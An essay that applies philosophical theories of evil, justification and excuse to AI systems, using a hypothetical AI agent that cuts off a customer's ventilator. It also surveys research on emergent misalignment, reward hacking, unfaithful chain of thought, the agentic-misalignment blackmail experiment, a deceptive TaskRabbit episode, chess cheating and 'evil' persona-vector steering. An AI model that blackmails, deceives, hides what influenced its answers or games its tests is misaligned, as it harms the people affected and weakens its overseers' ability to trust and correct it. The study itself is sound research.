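Eve Garrard explains evil as a failure to respond to reasons. Suppose a woman sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. The child's need is so urgent that keeping the woman's clothes clean is no reason to stay on the bank. Garrard says that the need "silences" the wish for clean clothes. An evildoer silences the child's need instead, thinking about his clothes and giving her danger no weight at all. He seems evil even though he bears the child no ill will and takes no pleasure in her death.

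Critics say Garrard's condition excludes too much. If a man feels a slight urge to rescue the child but not enough to get his clothes dirty, the child's danger carries some weight with him, so on Garrard's theory he does no evil. *A Conception of Evil* adds the case of a sadist who tortures people precisely because their screams matter to him, and who finds it thrilling to break a rule he fully recognises.

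To do evil in Garrard's sense, an agent must be able to treat danger to life as a reason and have failed to do so. The electricity company's agent acted on a £90 debt and gave a man's life no weight, but this fits Garrard's description only if the agent has that ability. A vending machine that keeps a starving man's coin also gives his hunger no weight, but it hasn't silenced anything, because it can't respond to reasons. If the company's agent spares most customers who are ill, however their files describe the illness, it probably can treat danger to life as a reason. If a customer's health never affects its decisions, it is more like the vending machine.

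### Combining the conditions

In *A Conception of Evil*, Formosa argues that we need to consider both the victim and the wrongdoer. On this account, an act is evil if it is wrong, if the wrongdoer is at least partly responsible for harm that would normally end or wreck someone's life, and if the wrongdoer deserves our strongest moral condemnation. Whether they deserve it depends on their intention, motive and situation, the degree of harm, and how the act affects them.

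This explains why Dave's case differs from that of a Nazi official who organises transport to the death camps. The official may not hate anyone, but he knows where the trains are going and is coldly indifferent. Formosa allows that people can do evil purposely, knowingly, recklessly or, in extreme cases, negligently.

Geoffrey Scarre objects that some acts seem evil without doing much damage, such as knocking the crutches out of a disabled old man's hands. Formosa replies that this would normally cause serious harm, such as broken bones and a loss of independence. He then imagines a case in which the man isn't seriously harmed and the attacker is a bored teenager showing off to his friends. He concludes that the boy is "a stupid and thoughtless kid" rather than an evildoer.

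A more basic problem is that people can all accept Formosa's definition and still disagree about whether someone deserves our strongest condemnation. He says that a theory of evil shouldn't be so vague that it adds little to the concept. His list of factors helps, but it doesn't include a way to weigh them.

Todd Calder argues, more exactly, that to do evil an agent must desire someone's significant harm, or desire something that can't happen without that harm, for an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if achieving it and causing the harm would be no better than giving it up and avoiding the harm. This condition covers a serial killer who takes no pleasure in killing, as long as his goal is unworthy. It seems not to cover a mine owner who ignores warnings that a tunnel will probably collapse and hopes that it will hold. He wants the miners to live, but if they die, many people would call what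 he did evil.

The second half of Calder's condition means that the agent could meet it without wanting anyone to die, provided that it has desires at all. Under Ward and co-authors' test of intention, the agent didn't intend the customer's death, since it would have cut off his supply even if he had been certain to die anyway. But it did aim to cut off the supply, and he couldn't survive without it. Recovering £90 is plainly not a worthy enough goal to justify his death.

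### Arendt and Eichmann

In 1961 Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi camps, and Hannah Arendt reported on the trial for *The New Yorker*. Ten years earlier she had written about "radical evil", which makes human beings superfluous and doesn't come from any motive we can understand. But she thought Eichmann was "terrifyingly normal" and had no motive beyond getting ahead in his career.

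Arendt attributed Eichmann's crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness", which she said was "by no means identical with stupidity", and called this the banality of evil. He was capable enough to move huge numbers of people across a continent at war, but in her view he failed to consider what he was doing to them. If she was right, someone can take part in one of the worst crimes in history without hatred, cruelty or any wish to do wrong.

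Historians have since challenged Arendt's picture of Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2014) draws on his writings and recorded conversations from his years in hiding in Argentina, where he presented himself to former Nazis as a committed enemy of the Jews and regretted that the killing had not gone further. In court, where his life was at stake, he had a strong reason to seem like a dull official. The Holocaust historian Christopher Browning thinks that Arendt described a real type of perpetrator but chose the wrong man as her example. Her general thesis can survive this criticism, but it needs better examples.

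Card and Calder dispute Arendt's suggestion that ordinary people can be regular sources of evil. Calder also points out that people can deceive themselves about what they are doing by not asking questions, or by turning their attention away when they are close to an answer. If Eichmann did this, his failure to think was partly his own doing and served a purpose.

In *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, Barry argues that an act is evil only if the person who does it feels no regret, remorse or shame. He notes that many who took part in massacres later had nightmares, suffered from depression or drank heavily, and infers that much of what they did was not evil. His argument is hard to accept. Nightmares that begin afterwards don't show that a man felt remorse while he was shooting. And if he did feel it and carried on, his victims could reasonably object to counting it in his favour.

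If Arendt is right about the general point, a machine may be able to do evil even if it hates nobody. But "thoughtless" fits the electricity company's agent badly, because it worked out that the customer would probably die. Its failure to let this affect its decision is closer to what Garrard describes.

### Evil acts and evil people

Hacker thinks that anyone who intentionally does evil, without justification or extenuating circumstances, is evil, and that further crimes add to the evil they have done without making them more evil. Most people assume, by contrast, that a person can do one evil thing without being thoroughly evil.

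Many philosophers instead define an evil person as someone with a lasting disposition. Barry defends the view that evil people are simply those disposed to perform evil acts. Stanley Benn describes a man who is completely paralysed and unable to speak, and who spends his life hating everyone around him and enjoying their misfortunes. The man appears to be evil but can't do anything wrong, which seems to count against Barry's view. Barry answers that the man still has the disposition but his condition masks it, just as a crystal vase in bubble wrap is still fragile even though it won't break if we drop it.

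In Stanley Milgram's experiments, most participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. If a disposition to do evil were enough to make someone evil, then we might all be evil. Russell therefore counts people as evil only if they are strongly disposed to do evil when nobody is deceiving, threatening, coercing or pressuring them. Calder replies that some environments may make people evil, and that we should guard against those environments.

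A language model might refuse to write threats for almost everyone but write one when a user tricks it. On Russell's view, this doesn't show that the model is evil, just as Milgram's experiments don't show that the participants who gave in to pressure were evil. His view also assumes that people who aren't under such pressure do what they truly want, and it is unclear what this would mean for a network that developers have trained to play an assistant.

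Barry's vase raises the question of whether safety training is like wrapping the vase in bubble wrap or like changing the glass. If training only keeps a harmful disposition from showing, the model still has the disposition. If it changes the weights so that no ordinary situation would bring out the harmful behaviour, the disposition may be gone. Experiments on "evil" traits inside networks are relevant here, but a tendency to produce harmful text is an evil character only if producing harmful text can be an evil act.

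A model that usually behaves well could still be evil. Daniel Haybron argues that evil people are vicious almost all the time, but critics object with the example of Bob, who regularly tortures children for fun and also volunteers at a home for the elderly with real compassion. Most people would call Bob evil. Similarly, if a single character were responsible for all of a model's conversations, being kind in a million of them wouldn't excuse it for deliberately tormenting a few people.

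### Should we stop using the word?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil*, words for "evil" have become less common in many European languages since the seventeenth century, when doctors, philosophers and even theologians began to prefer terms such as "harm" and "misfortune". Some philosophers would like to abandon the concept.

One of their arguments is that "evil" implies demons or dark forces. Defenders reply that none of the accounts above mentions anything supernatural.

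Another argument is that the word "evil" explains nothing. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England tortured and murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger. Philip Cole thinks people call such acts evil because they can't explain why these boys did it when others from similar backgrounds don't, and that the word only names their ignorance. Garrard disagrees, arguing that if evil acts come from a particular kind of motivation, calling an act evil at least partly explains why it happened.

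Sceptics also consider the word "evil" dangerous. George W. Bush's description of Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" probably made peaceful relations with them less likely. People who believe that evildoers can't change may see no alternative to locking them up permanently or killing them. Friedrich Nietzsche thought weak people had invented the concept out of resentment, to take revenge on the powerful. Card answers that victims who call something evil are often just recognising that someone has wronged them. She adds that people also misuse "right" and "wrong", but nobody proposes abandoning those words.

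Cole's objection is particularly strong when applied to a machine. Calling the Gemini message evil doesn't explain why that conversation led to a threat when countless others didn't. To prevent another threat, an engineer needs to know what in the training or the conversation produced this one. But Cole could be right about chatbots even if Garrard is right about people, because Garrard's explanation works only for agents that have motivations.

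### Evil without a mind

Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that harm from autonomous software fits neither category well, because people may not have intended or foreseen it and software is not a force of nature. They called such harm artificial evil.

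On their theory, whether an action is evil depends on the damage it does to the things it affects, which they tried to define mathematically, and neither the agent nor the victim needs a mind. In later work they separated accountability from responsibility. A program can be accountable for harm without deserving blame as a person would. Being accountable means that we may trace the harm to the program and then modify or delete it.

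By this standard, the electricity company's agent does evil, but so does a ten-line script that disconnects every customer in debt without reading any notes. The concept could help engineers record and prevent unintended harm, but it is much closer to the broad sense of "evil" than to the narrow one. Card refuses to call earthquakes evils unless moral agents cause or could prevent them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as universally accepted that only someone morally responsible can perform an evil action.

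The table compares what each account would require for the agent that cut off the ventilator to count as malicious or evil. We already know that the agent caused severe harm and had predicted it in writing.

| Account | Motive or feeling required | What the agent would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | None | Nothing |
| Card | None | Culpability |
| Russell | None in particular | Culpability for an extreme wrong |
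| Formosa | None in particular, but motives count | Responsibility, and enough against it to deserve our strongest condemnation |
| Calder | Desire for the harm, or for something that can't happen without it | Desires and culpability |
| Garrard | Blindness to a decisive reason | Reasons-responsiveness and culpability |
| Steiner | Pleasure in doing wrong | Feelings and culpability |

Machines can therefore most easily count as evil under accounts that don't require a particular motive, but a culpability requirement may still exclude them. That requirement can also bring back some of the mental conditions that Card seemed to avoid. Philosophers usually hold that an evildoer must act voluntarily, must intend or foresee the victim's suffering, and must lack a justification. A written prediction of suffering counts as foresight only if the agent believed it. We can blame a negligent person who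 didn't foresee the harm, but only because she could and should have paid attention.

The Gemini message differs from the ventilator case because the student survived. On Card's definition, the message could still be an evil if it put his life at serious risk and something was to blame for it, even if nothing wished him harm. It would be malicious only if something wanted to hurt him, whether or not the message put him in any danger.

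## Does a justification change the moral verdict on a harmful act?

If a clerk cuts off the power to a customer's ventilator and the customer dies, people will want to know why she did it. Her answer could change what they think of the act, what they think of her, or neither.

### One death, three defences

Suppose a storm has brought a live cable down on a school bus. The clerk can save the children only by cutting the line that also supplies the customer, and she cuts it knowing that he will probably die. If saving them outweighs the harm to him, she has a justification, a consideration that makes a normally wrong act permissible.

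Now suppose there is no storm, and someone has filed the note about the ventilator under the wrong name. The clerk disconnects a man who owes £90 and has no reason to suspect that he is ill. Cutting him off is still wrong, but she has an excuse, so she isn't to blame for it.

Finally, suppose the clerk is psychotic and believes that the customer is a demon who feeds on electricity. She has an exemption, so we shouldn't treat her as open to blame at all, at least while her illness lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example to explain the M'Naghten rules, under which people are legally insane if a disease of the mind prevents them from knowing what they are doing or that it is wrong.

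The customer dies in every version, but the right response differs. We would want the clerk who saw the fallen cable to do the same again. After the filing mistake, we would want the company to correct its records, and we would want a doctor to treat the deluded clerk.

People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about whether a particular justification succeeds. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Claudia Card bases her theory of evil on supposedly indisputable atrocities, including the bombing of Hiroshima. Defenders of the bombing say it ended the war and saved more lives than it took. If they are right, the bombing was a terrible harm but not an evil.

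In 2002 Card counted a harm as evil only if someone culpably inflicted or tolerated it. By 2010 she defined evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". The later definition depends less on a particular person's guilt and more on whether anything could excuse the wrong. This suits social practices such as slavery, which have no mind that could be guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Card's theory still restricts motives indirectly, because it does not count people as evildoers if their aims justify the harm they foresee. The clerk who saves the children therefore does no evil on Card's account, although she knowingly causes a death.

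### Having a justification, believing in one and giving one

Suppose the clerk cut the line to save the children, but the cable was dead and they were never in danger. She believed she had a justification. If normative reasons are facts, as most philosophers think, she was wrong, but her honest mistake may excuse her.

In another version, the cable was live but the clerk didn't know about it. She cut the man off because she hated him, and she heard about the bus only when the police arrived. She can truthfully tell them that cutting the line saved the children, but that wasn't why she did it. Philosophers disagree about whether a justification unknown to the agent makes her act permissible. Even those who think it does can condemn the clerk for acting out of hatred.

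### People who think the harm is right

A harder case is a clerk who knows all the facts and sincerely thinks the customer ought to die. She might belong to a movement that considers people who depend on machines a burden on everyone else. Her sincerity doesn't justify the killing, because her belief about these people is false. The dispute is over whether her sincerity excuses her.

Ignorance of ordinary facts often excuses people who cause harm. In an example based on Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, a man shoots into some bushes on a country estate and hits someone he had no reason to think was there. Philosophers since Aristotle have added that ignorance excuses people only if they aren't responsible for it. A clerk who never opens customers' files can't defend herself by saying she hadn't read the note in one of them.

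It is more controversial whether ignorance of right and wrong also excuses a harmful act. In 1987 the philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, whose father is a dictator who enjoys having innocent people tortured. JoJo spends much of his childhood with his father and grows up to share his values. Wolf thinks we shouldn't hold JoJo responsible for torturing people, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. She compares him to someone with psychosis, who can't judge the world accurately.

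Wolf's argument depends on what JoJo can judge, so it doesn't extend to everyone with monstrous opinions. The clerk may have joined her movement as an adult, after years of hearing other views. If sincere conviction were enough to excuse her, a fanatic would be less to blame than someone who does the same thing with a bad conscience, which seems backwards.

Many psychopaths can say which acts are wrong but don't seem to care. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat inclined to avoid it. On their view, psychopaths know only that other people disapprove. Externalists think moral knowledge requires only the ability to tell right from wrong, which psychopaths appear to have.

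In Eve Garrard's theory, whether an act is evil doesn't depend on the wrongdoer's sincerity. Garrard distinguishes two kinds of silencing. The customer's need to breathe metaphysically silences the £90 debt, which means that the debt is no reason at all to cut him off, whatever anyone thinks. A clerk psychologically silences his need if she gives it no weight in her thinking. If she then cuts him off because of the debt, she does evil in Garrard's sense. Saying later "He owed us £90" doesn't justify her act even weakly, because the debt doesn't count in favour of it at all.

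The objection that Garrard's definition excludes too much also applies to the case of the clerk in the movement. If she regards the man's death as sad but necessary for a better society, she gives his life some weight, so the definition doesn't cover her. Her regret seems a poor reason to treat her more leniently.

Some sincere beliefs result from self-deception. Jones (1999), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that self-deceivers notice each time they turn their attention away from the evidence, even if they don't notice the overall pattern. They could have kept looking at the evidence each time, which is a reason to blame them. In Todd Calder's theory of evil character, a desire counts against someone if, were she not deceiving herself, she would recognise it as a desire for serious harm in pursuit of an unworthy goal.

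### What is a model's stated justification?

Suppose the AI agent that disconnected the customer writes, "Company policy requires disconnection after three warnings." This could be the reason it acted. It could be a rationalisation that the model produced to fit a decision it had reached in some other way. It could also be text that suits the character, like a plausible speech a novelist might write for a corrupt official.

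Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons include what influenced its answer by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic used this method in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) and found that models often relied on a hint without mentioning it.

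*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies a similar test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, but checks the chain of thought and the final answer separately. In 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model, 55.4 per cent of the responses acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought, 0.5 per cent only in the answer, and 11.8 per cent in neither. The rest, about a third, mentioned it in both.

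If an official tells the public that she weighed the evidence, but writes in her diary that she followed a tip from her boss, her public explanation is a rationalisation. A user who reads only a model's final answer may often be in the same position as the public. Reading the chain of thought helps, but the chain of thought didn't mention the hint in about one case in eight.

Models also give bad reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines solutions in which a model takes an illogical step and presents it as sound. To test whether models could recognise such steps, the researchers showed them their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found fault with all 13 of its solutions in which people had confirmed such a step. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of their mistakes. But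 Claude also found fault with 40 of the 56 other solutions, so it may just tend to find fault with solutions in general. Recognising a mistake on a second reading also doesn't show that the model was aware of it when it wrote the solution.

These tests can't easily tell a rationalisation from text that suits the character. To separate the two, researchers could have the agent handle the same file while playing a strict official, a kindly one and a cynic. Suppose it disconnected the customer every time, but cited policy when playing the strict official, the customer's long-term interests when playing the kindly one, and profit when playing the cynic. The justification would then depend on the character, and the decision on something else. If the decision changed along with the justification, the stated reason would more likely be the one the agent acted on.

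### The same code with and without a good purpose

In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors trained models on the same harmful act with and without a justification. "Conditional misalignment" (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends that work.

Betley's team further trained language models on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code that an attacker could exploit, without being asked to and without telling the user. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what they would wish for. The models sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about simple facts, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. About 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers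 had tried to prevent. This rose to 65 per cent when the researchers changed the questions to resemble programming tasks. The effect is called emergent misalignment, and according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

One control group of models was trained on secure code and didn't become broadly misaligned. A second was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training data the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard questions either.

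The second control resembles a philosopher's thought experiment, since the assistant does the same thing in both cases and only the reason differs. Betley's team suggested that the stated purpose matters because it explains the assistant's behaviour without malicious intent. Training makes the network more likely to write insecure code, and one way this can happen is that the network comes to portray an assistant who secretly harms users. Such a character would plausibly give bad medical advice too. But a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who needs it, so the network can learn from those examples without changing the character.

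If a locksmith opens a stranger's door at night, we may start to distrust him in general, but not if we learn that the owner had locked herself out. What the network learns about the assistant also depends on the circumstances of the act, but that doesn't yet show that the network treats the teacher's purpose as a justification.

### An instruction to be evil works too

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve justification. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. The instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, so training did less to change the model's general behaviour. Tan and colleagues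 call this inoculation prompting, and they think the legitimate purpose in Betley's experiment works the same way.

Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment. The line neither permits the insecure code nor gives a good reason for it. Morally, it is the opposite of saying the code is for a class, but both lead the reader to expect faulty code. If the effect depended on whether the act was justified, the line should have made the misalignment worse.

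Tan and colleagues found that models became somewhat misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Telling the models during training that they were malicious and evil reduced this misalignment too, even though these tastes needed no justification.

The content of the instruction matters. A similar line that said the model wrote code, but didn't mention errors, had no protective effect. Other results suggest that the network responds more to particular words than to their meaning. "You are malicious" reduced misalignment almost to zero, while "You are evil" did much less. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model on lists of numbers from another model that had been told to love owls, and the newly trained model picked up the preference. An instruction to hate owls during training prevented this about as well as an instruction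 to love them, but an instruction to love birds did not.

Inoculated models also kept writing insecure code without the instruction. Models from Betley's legitimate-purpose group wrote it about as often as models trained without a stated purpose. By contrast, a programmer who wrote faulty code only because a class needed it would stop when the class ended.

### Permission to cheat

Anthropic studied a more realistic kind of bad conduct in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking" (2025). Developers often train models by rewarding them for writing programs that pass automatic tests. A model may learn to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test can run. This is called reward hacking. Anthropic's models learned to cheat like this, and then also sabotaged AI safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Dubiński and colleagues report that this broader misalignment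 fell by 75 to 90 per cent when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable. Anthropic has since begun using such instructions to train Claude.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more willing to do other harm. One test gave a trading assistant the chance to gain more influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. When the training instructions said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the models cheated just as much but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Such permission may not help in every model, since Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit in the models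 it tested.

The researchers also tried giving the model the justification in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat in training, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others (higher is worse).

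Judged only by what it says, this model is like the sincere perpetrator. It states the justification and defends it when challenged, but the justification doesn't limit what it learns from cheating. One possibility is that it never had the belief and only learned to talk as if it did. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, a state in the network counts as a belief only if the network relies on it, and this network didn't seem to rely on the justification. However, people can also become worse by doing things they sincerely think are harmless. Someone who sees nothing wrong with small lies may find larger ones easier after a year of telling small ones. Jose and Stastny favour a third explanation, that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. Similar documents worked as intended when they linked cheating to ethical opinions that the model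 had not already associated with it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with an invented token that had no earlier associations. They trained a model on documents saying that AI systems may behave unsafely for research purposes in a setting marked by this token, and behave well elsewhere. In one document, an assistant tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest, and a researcher's note says the advice is deliberately bad. The team then trained the model to give risky advice in the marked setting and tested it without the token. On a range of other tests, its rate of misalignment was 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for a model that had the same token in its instructions but had not been trained on the documents.

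The marker therefore worked only when the model had learned what it stood for. This is some of the best evidence that the content of a permission matters, not just its presence. But the method worked reliably in only one of three model sizes and was no better than ordinary inoculation prompting. Instructions that resembled those used in training also brought back some of the misalignment.

### Does the model understand the permission?

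Dubiński and colleagues found that mentioning a legitimate purpose can make a model behave badly, which should not happen if the model understood that such a purpose makes insecure code acceptable. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, adding that the answer would contain no deliberate errors and was for legitimate purposes only, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. For example, the model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code. It was also almost absent in GPT-4o trained on the legitimate-purpose examples, so the result depends on the model.

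An instruction can trigger a trained behavior even when it contradicts the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler unless their instructions resembled this one. But some often claimed to be him when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which a reader who understood the instruction would recognize as the opposite request.

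Training that includes a chain of thought reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers to trivia questions as a game. When they later repeated the game's instruction, 18.4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on answers from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning included, reduced this to 3.1 per cent, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted wrong answers. But training on those answers without the reasoning still reduced the rate to 6.3 per cent, so the explanation can account for only a small part of the improvement.

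Understanding a permission also means knowing what it can and can't make acceptable. Taking a neighbour's bicycle is wrong only without her consent, so if she lets you take it, you aren't stealing it. Similarly, a developer can permit cheating on a programming test because the test belongs to the developer. Faulty code for a class is acceptable for a different reason, namely that nobody will rely on it. But a manager's permission doesn't make it acceptable for the clerk to cut off the customer's ventilator, because the manager has no right to give away the customer's life.

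Researchers could test whether models distinguish a context that makes insecure code harmless from one that only makes it unsurprising. They could train one model on insecure code for a class and another on the same code for a hospital, with a note from the user saying that weaknesses are allowed and that patients' records will depend on the program from tomorrow. Faulty code would be unsurprising in both cases, but harmless only in the class. If both models behaved equally well afterwards, the stated purpose would be working in the same way as the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", by making the faulty code unsurprising. If only the second model became broadly misaligned, the models would have responded to something closer to what makes the code acceptable.

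## When a model does harm, is it malice, error or something else?

In 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", an experiment in which a language model acted as an assistant for a fictional company. The model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair with a colleague. This employee might have blocked the objective the researchers had set, and the model blackmailed the employee.

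If a human assistant did this, we would assume that she wanted something and was willing to hurt someone to get it. For a language model, at least four explanations are possible:

- *Malice.* The model wanted the employee to suffer.
- *Means to an end.* The model wanted to reach its objective, and blackmail was a way to do it.
- *A portrayed villain.* The emails read like the plot of a thriller, and the network continued them with the sort of character who appears in thrillers.
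- *Incoherent failure.* The model lost track of what it was doing, and the threat served no goal that it would pursue for long.

Researchers could tell these apart by changing the experiment and seeing what the model does. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the experiment | Malice | Means to an end | Portrayed villain | Incoherent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a harmless way to reach the objective | Still threatens | Takes the harmless way | Probably still threatens | No steady pattern |
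| Keep the same options but make the story dull | Still threatens | Still threatens | Stops | No steady pattern |
| Repeat the experiment unchanged | Usually threatens | Usually threatens | Usually threatens | Does something different each time |

Researchers can apply Ward and co-authors' test of intention by giving the model a harmless way to reach its objective. If the model then stops threatening people, it didn't intend anyone's suffering.

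Malice and the portrayal of a villain can both explain the same harmful act. Marks and colleagues think that goals belong to the character rather than the network, so a villain who wants to hurt the employee could be malicious in the strict sense. The two explanations still lead to different predictions about when the harm will happen again. A model that threatens people only in melodramatic scenarios is less dangerous in ordinary office work than one that threatens people in any setting.

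### The blackmail experiment and its critics

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want it to have. In the ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

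Summerfield and colleagues think the blackmail experiment may have prompted its result in a similar way. They report that the experimenters acknowledged in the supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore shows that a model can blackmail someone, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work. It also can't show whether the model acted out of malice or only as a means to its goal, because the model had no harmless way to reach that goal.

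Their other complaints concern the wider field. One is that researchers rely on striking stories. In a famous example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that keeps out automated programs, and pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. Another complaint is that researchers count innocent behaviour as scheming. A study of models playing chess against a strong program classed some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although the model might simply have played badly. (The same study had much better evidence against OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games.)

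They also think a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then let it find out that another is better. Nobody will be alarmed if it sometimes recommends the first and sometimes the second. In their view, many experiments on scheming also give the model two conflicting instructions, but one of the options is disabling a safety mechanism or refusing to shut down.

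The comparison with desserts is fair for judging whether the model has a hidden goal of its own, but less fair for judging whether its training prevents harm. Developers train assistants to refuse to hurt people, and this training ought to make a model treat blackmail differently from recommending a dessert.

Defenders of the blackmail experiment reply that it was a stress test, and that Anthropic presented it as one. A single case, however contrived, is enough to refute the claim that a model never blackmails people. They accept that a study of how likely a model is to misbehave needs careful control conditions, since researchers can get almost any behaviour by asking for it.

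The two sides disagree most about words like "willing" and "intentionally". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster. The gangster will break a rival's knees on stage, but we learn nothing from this about what the actor wants or how he behaves at home. Defenders of these words think the comparison supports them, because we can properly say that the gangster wants to hurt his rival. They add that people who use a chatbot mostly deal with its usual assistant character, so that character's aims matter whether or not the network has any. This reply justifies describing the blackmailer as a character with aims, but it doesn't address the doubt raised by the actor comparison, because it doesn't show that the usual assistant shares those aims.

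### A direction called "evil"

Looking inside the network might show whether it is portraying a villain. In 2025 Runjin Chen and co-authors described persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as evil or flattery. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to models that have not yet had any training as assistants. They found the vector for "evil" in four steps:

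1. They gave the model a description of a man called Alex, who in one version wants to make others suffer and in another wants to help them. The model then continued sentences such as one that begins with Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet.
2. A second language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that scored well enough on both.
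3. They averaged the network's activity over the evil continuations and over the kind ones.
4. They subtracted the second average from the first.

A real network's activity at each layer consists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the evil average is (3, 1) and the kind average is (1, 1), the vector is (2, 0). Adding it to the network's activity raises the first number and leaves the second alone. Researchers call this steering. In full, they replace the activity *h* with

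*h* + *c* · *μ* · *v* / |*v*|

where *v* is the vector, |*v*| is its length, *μ* is the typical size of the network's activity at that layer and *c* sets the strength.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies of the network from throughout its pre-training. They could extract a working "evil" vector after only 0.22 per cent of pre-training. The vector changed a good deal after that, but the early versions still affected the finished assistant. The effect could be modest. In one test on the model at the end of pre-training, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100.

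These results bear on whether safety training changes a model's dispositions or only hides them. Post-training made the model harder to steer towards evil, mostly at the stage where developers train it on pairs of better and worse answers. The direction used for steering remained, which is some evidence that training only hides dispositions. But any network that can write a convincing villain needs some way to represent villainy, so the direction could remain even if the model weren't disposed to evil. Steering is also an intervention that ordinary users don't make. If a surgeon could make a kind person cruel by stimulating part of her brain, we wouldn't conclude that she had been cruel all along.

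It is also unclear how well the vector matches what philosophers mean by evil. The researchers define an evil character as one who, out of malice, sets out to hurt people, manipulate them or make them suffer. This is closer to malice than to evil in the narrow sense. The definition does not require serious harm, so it covers spiteful remarks that philosophers would not call evil. The researchers' example of an evil answer is advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's wallet and return the wallet empty. Claudia Card would not count this as an evil unless the loss made the neighbour's life intolerable. But the definition does require malice, so it leaves out the doctors in the Tuskegee experiments and an official who organises deportations without hating anyone.

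Much of the text that the researchers classed as evil doesn't fit their definition. They sorted it using four "roots of evil" from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to something else, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. The first was the most common in text from steered models. Such harm isn't malice, though Todd Calder's theory can count it as evil if the goal is unworthy. Sadism, which comes closest to Hillel Steiner's account of evil as pleasure in wrongdoing, became more common early in pre-training.

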